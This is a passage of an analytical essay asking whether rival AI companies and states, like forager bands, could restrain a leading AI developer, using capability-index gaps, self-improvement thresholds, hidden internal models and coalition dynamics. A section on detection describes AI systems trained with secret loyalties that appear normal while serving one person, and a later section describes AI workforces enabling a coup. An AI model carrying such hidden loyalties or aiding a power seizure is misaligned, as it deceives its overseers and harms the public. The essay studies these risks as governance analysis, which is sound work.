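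No state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's AI project to keep it from gaining dominance. This is weak evidence about MAIM, because successful deterrence would make sabotage unnecessary, and successful covert sabotage might look like an accident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel could help a government tell an accident from an attack, but it gives neither side a way to stop the other's AI program.

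## Whether peers could restrain a leading AI developer

Foragers can restrain an upstart without a government partly because of how they live. The argument that AI developers could do the same starts from five conditions in a mobile forager band:

1. The strongest man is not much stronger than a coalition of his peers.
2. The others notice a bid for power early.
3. They can punish him at little risk or expense.
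4. They share an interest in having nobody above them.
5. He depends on them.

If these conditions also hold among AI developers, a leading developer's peers could restrain it without a higher authority. A band can sometimes succeed without one of the conditions, as when /Twi's neighbors killed him even though attacking him was very dangerous. But a group that lacked several of the conditions would be too unlike a forager band for the comparison to be very useful.

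### How far ahead the leader is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026. They held the top score for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

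Companies kept the lead much longer than individual models did, because new OpenAI models often overtook older ones. By Epoch's scores, an OpenAI model ranked first for nearly all of the period from September 2024 to June 2026. Google took the lead twice, for about three weeks each time. OpenAI's long lead suggests that its peers were not restraining it as a forager band restrains a would-be dominant.

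But OpenAI's margin was often tiny. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 0.29-point gap equals about eight days of progress. The margins of error are several points wide, so Anthropic may have been ahead.

Later results are similar. Artificial Analysis, a company that also tests AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 joint first on its index on September 7, 2026. By mid-November, on a newer version of that index, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 on the same version, so OpenAI had gained about five points in eleven weeks. At that pace, OpenAI was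 six to seven weeks behind Anthropic.

Even the ranking of developers depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's new model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. OpenAI chose which comparisons to publish, but a developer that leads on only some tests is in a poor position to dominate others.

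States are further apart than companies. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. So the condition holds well among the top American companies and less well between the United States and China.

### Whether rivals' strength adds up

Suppose one developer acquires five times as much computing power as each of its rivals, the same ratio as between a man of ability 10 and peers of ability 2. Three rivals would probably win under the square law, but five would be needed for an even chance if their strengths simply add.

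The choice of rule matters because the leader has few rivals. If it has four serious competitors and all four unite, they would probably win under the square law but probably lose under simple addition.

Both rules assume that the rivals combine their resources, but normally they don't. Four men can hit the same opponent, but four companies that each train their own model repeat much of one another's work and end up with four similar models, not one that is four times as good. As long as they compete separately, adding more companies may do nothing to close the gap with the leader.

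Epoch's data allow a rough estimate of the size of that gap. Multiplying the computing power used for training by some factor raises a model's score by about 6.5 times the natural logarithm of that factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes the 6.5 figure from Epoch's work. Five times the computing power would therefore add about 10.5 points, or nine months of progress at 14 points a year.

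If two rivals trained one model on their combined computers, the leader's advantage would fall to about 22 weeks. With three rivals it would be 12 weeks, with four about five weeks, and with five it would disappear. However, the companies would have to share their designs, agree on who controls the joint model, and keep that model from posing the same problem as the leader's.

The square law might fit other kinds of pressure better. Rivals that cut prices while hiring away a leader's researchers force it to divide its money between defenses. But the law can still fail, for instance in a cyberattack, where fixing a flaw in a program protects the company from every attacker who relied on it. Adding attackers therefore helps less than it does in a fistfight.

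A refusal to deal can fail if a single member breaks it. If three of four chip suppliers refuse to serve a leading AI developer, the developer can still buy from the fourth, provided that supplier has enough chips. The condition about relative strength is therefore only half met, because the leader is not far ahead of any one rival, but its rivals have no ready way to combine their strength.

### Whether a lead can compound

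A lead of a few weeks could grow if the best AI system helps its developer build a better one sooner, and that one helps build the next. Cunningham and colleagues modeled this loop to find out when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without additional staff or computers. They multiply three quantities:

1. **The return on research.** They set this at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort that goes into improving them have both roughly tripled each year.
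2. **What better AI adds to research.** This is the proportional increase in research productivity for each additional point on Epoch's index.
3. **What better algorithms add to AI.** They set this at 6.5, assuming that a more efficient algorithm helps as much as an equal increase in computing power.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. To reach that threshold, each additional index point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from reports on how much AI speeds up engineers, that the actual gain has been about 9 percent, which gives a product of about 0.6. They add that the gain has been rising lately and that their estimate is very uncertain.

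The same threshold should determine whether followers catch up, if two developers have equal staff and computing power and learn nothing from each other. Below the threshold, the growing difficulty of finding new improvements outweighs the help from better AI, so the follower advances faster and the gap narrows. Above it, the leader advances faster and the gap widens, so the leader could escape its peers' reach even if nobody did anything domineering.

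The companies' own figures on automated research sound more dramatic. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, however, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

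Only the code figure can be compared with the threshold. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 25 points between September 2024 and April 2026. If research productivity had grown eightfold over that period, each point would have added about 9 percent, or about 12 percent counting from December 2024. Both are below the 15 percent threshold, and the true gain is probably smaller, because writing code is only part of research. The 26 percent figure measures how much work AI does, and the 100-fold increase measures how much computing power it uses. Both may be very different from how much research has sped up.

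These figures are already slightly old. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). So leads were probably not compounding on their own in 2026, but they might begin to.

A developer's lead can also compound through revenue, because a better model earns more money to buy computers for training an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues say this feedback loop is obviously already happening within single companies. The loop does not clearly favor the leader, because AI companies have paid for most of their computers with investors' money, and investors who missed the chance to back the leader can still back the runner-up.

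Acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process came to need a tenth as much computing power, training would become nearly twice as efficient. But even if it needed none, efficiency would only double, so progress would stall until AI could improve the other process too. Such a spurt might extend a six-week lead to six months and then let peers catch up. They would be safe in the long run only if the leader could not use those six months to make its position permanent.

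A developer could also accelerate in some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy. A company whose AI excelled only at improving algorithms would not necessarily gain power over anyone. But the narrow abilities might include coding in general, and a system that codes very well may also be very good at breaking into other people's computers.

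### Whether the others would notice

Foragers see one another all day, but AI developers' peers mostly see finished products.

An index can rank only models that somebody has tested. The data behind Epoch's count of leading models list Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as unreleased, the latter without a release date, and neither has a score. If a developer used its best model internally for three months before releasing it, it could have a hidden lead of 3.5 points, about twelve times the gap between the top two public models in June 2026.

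Mythos Preview shows what a few months of restricted access can involve. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find software flaws on its own, and that selected partners had already been using it to find and fix them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic openly used its lead to help others protect themselves, but a company that wanted to dominate its rivals could have kept the flaws secret.

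Rivals and governments can usually find a large data center before a release, because it takes months to build and uses as much electricity as a city. But they cannot see what runs inside, so they cannot tell whether a company is adding computers to serve its customers or to overpower its competitors. The data center would look much the same in either case.

Another kind of bid for power would be even harder to detect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that someone could train AI systems to have secret loyalties, so that they work normally while serving one person's interests. If governments and companies used such systems widely, a leader could gain influence inside the organizations that were supposed to restrain it. Hadza men do not face this problem, because their own arrows cannot secretly serve a rival.

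Employees and embedded evaluators can see at least some unreleased models, but they still have to recognize a bid for power. Among the !Kung, everyone knows the signs that a young hunter is becoming arrogant, but nobody has agreed on what the first signs of a bid for power would be in an AI company, because building more powerful models is its ordinary business.

### Sanctions and the incentive to race

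Foragers can restrain a successful hunter by insulting his meat, which takes little effort. But an AI developer that restrains a rival usually gives up something valuable, such as sales or its position among the leading developers, while every other company gets the same protection without giving up anything. This is the second-order free-rider problem, and antitrust law makes it worse by adding legal risk when companies act together.

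Customers have easier ways to punish a developer. If the next-best model is nearly as good, a business can switch to it with little loss, much as a !Kung family can move to another camp. This ease of leaving is the most hopeful part of the comparison. But customers mostly leave over price or quality. Their departure keeps a company from charging too much, but it might never affect a company that has dangerous ambitions if its products are excellent.

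Close competition also gives developers more to lose from restraint. In mid-November, a pause of between six and seven weeks would have cost Anthropic its lead over OpenAI if OpenAI had kept up its recent pace. A company with a two-year lead could pause for months and still be first.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company requires as its models become more powerful. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate protections. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the revised policy dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

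The change is reasonable if, as Anthropic has argued, pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to others. But if every developer adopted the same rule, nobody would pause while the top companies were only weeks apart. So small a gap lets rivals catch the leader, but it also gives every developer a reason to keep going. AI developers differ here from foragers, whose equality in strength does not require them to compete.

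The developers, like the men in a band, share an interest in not being dominated. But whether they would agree to have no alpha depends on how each rates its own chances of becoming one.

Suppose five developers each value dominance at 100, being dominated at 0 and a settled balance among equals at 30. A developer that gives itself a one-in-five chance of winning expects a value of 20 from racing, so it prefers the balance. If it believes its chance is two in five, it expects 40 and prefers to race. All five might believe this, even though their chances would then add up to 200 percent. Companies that raise billions of dollars by promising to win are likely to overestimate their chances.

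The balance becomes more attractive if losing is worse than 0, or if the race might end in a disaster that harms the winner too. Many leaders of AI companies say they fear such a disaster. This gives them a common interest in avoiding it, which a forager band lacks because a successful bully's own strength doesn't endanger him. It also means they have to restrain a dangerous technology rather than a dominant peer. They may all agree to slow the technology and still disagree about who should be ahead when they speed up again.

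### What the leader needs from others

A forager who drives away his campmates loses his hunting partners and his share of their meat. A leading AI developer also depends on others, for chips, electricity, money, staff and customers, but it needs its direct rivals much less. If they all closed, it would probably gain their customers and engineers.

Some people have more leverage over a leading AI developer than its peers do, even though the peers' position is more like that of the other hunters in a band. Staff are the best example. OpenAI could not have replaced 700 of its employees in 2023, so they could decide who ran the company. Staff keep that power only as long as their work is hard to replace.

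Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider this the central danger. People who have seized power have always needed others to cooperate, such as soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. If AI systems can do this work, someone could seize power with help from very few people. An AI workforce could also be loyal to whoever directs it, whereas human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

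Refusing to do what someone says, the most widespread form of resistance among foragers, works only when the person giving the orders needs the people who refuse. Inuttiaq had no other congregation to call on when the Utku stopped standing up for him in church, but an executive with a million capable AI agents could replace almost everyone who refused.

AI is still some way from completely replacing human workers. Claude may lead a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, but people supervise the work. A leading developer also still depends heavily on outsiders to make chips and run power plants. This dependence shrinks as AI improves, so peers have the most leverage early on, when the leader seems least threatening.

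### The leader's allies

A leader can recruit one of its peers against the others. If four rivals each have a fifth of the leader's strength, together they have a 0.76 chance of winning under the square law. If one of them joins the leader, the other three have only a 0.43 chance. The leader can offer that rival a great deal in return, such as access to its best model or a guaranteed share of the profits.

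A state would be a far more powerful ally than another company. It could give the leader land, electricity and secrecy, and stop rival developers from buying chips. In return, the state would get first use of the leader's AI. A coalition of other developers could not match this alliance, because the state can dissolve the coalition by law.

If the leading developer worked closely with the American government, the contest would be between countries, which are further apart in AI development than the leading companies are. The United States might have a lead of several months over China. Its rivals could threaten sabotage, but they would be trying to restrain a company partnered with a nuclear-armed state.

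Defenders of a balance of power see this as a reason to keep several strong developers. Hadshar and Davidson argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the leading Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Separate companies can compare one another's claims and give a government more than one supplier. If a president asked one company for help with something unlawful, another could expose the request or refuse to take part.

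That is a good argument against creating a single project, but it is a weaker claim than Boehm's, because several developers can make a takeover harder without being able to stop one. The balance also has to last. If leads begin to compound, a group of near-equals could become one leader and several distant followers, even if no company changes its behavior.

### When the coalition is the danger

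If the rivals did unite and could prevent any one company from getting too far ahead, they would control a great deal of computing power and have an established way of acting together. They could use both against a newcomer that had merely sold a better AI model at a lower price. Like the clique at the top in the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, such a coalition would leave out nearly everyone its decisions affected.

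Outsiders have some protection against such a cartel. The best model in Epoch's June data that anyone could download and run freely was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 152.72, which put it about seven months behind the leader. If the leading companies stopped improving their products in order to raise prices, free alternatives might catch up in less than a year.

The same fact would make a pause harder to sustain. If four or five companies stopped work for safety reasons, a freely available model would reach the point where they had stopped in about seven months, assuming its developers could keep advancing without more advanced models to learn from. An agreement that excluded these developers would not last long enough to settle a hard safety problem, and including them would make it more like a treaty between states than a pact among a few companies.

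The coalition could reduce the danger by restraining only specific conduct, such as hidden use of dangerous models, and by giving outsiders a part in deciding whom to punish. Forager bands partly involve outsiders when people who have no quarrel with the offender help judge him. For AI companies, the outsiders would be customers, independent researchers and governments, and giving them more say would make the arrangement depend less on peers alone.

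### Whether agreements need an enforcer

Developers are strongly tempted to cheat on an agreement when a few months of hidden work can decide who leads. A developer that promised to pause but secretly continued for three months could come out 3.5 points ahead. Its honest rivals would find out only when it released the model or an insider told them. Cheating is easier to detect in a forager camp, where a hunter who promised to share his meat could not secretly keep an animal as large as a giraffe for himself.

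Companies could begin as punishers do in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of coordinated punishment, by signaling that they will act if enough others do, for example through public pledges. But punishers in that model already know whom to punish. AI companies would first need a way to establish who had broken the agreement, and then a penalty that hurt the violator more than cheating had helped it.

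A government could require inspections and impose penalties that no group of companies could. It could also make a pause apply to everyone, so honest companies would not have to fear falling behind. Isak Utugile's court similarly relieved the !Kung of the risk of dealing with killers themselves.

If peers need an enforcer, they cannot restrain a leading developer by themselves, though they could still help. An inspector whose powers expired unless several parties renewed them would be somewhat like the police of the Cheyenne and Lakota bison hunts, whose authority ended with the hunting season, although it is much harder to take power back from a modern state.

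A government that gained control of the leading developer could itself dominate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend restrictions on governments as well as companies, including rules against using AI to help with a coup and independent checks for secret loyalties. They also want several bodies that oversee one another to have access to the most capable systems. If only the executive branch had access, a legislature or court trying to restrain it would have to rely on weaker AI or on what the executive chose to reveal.
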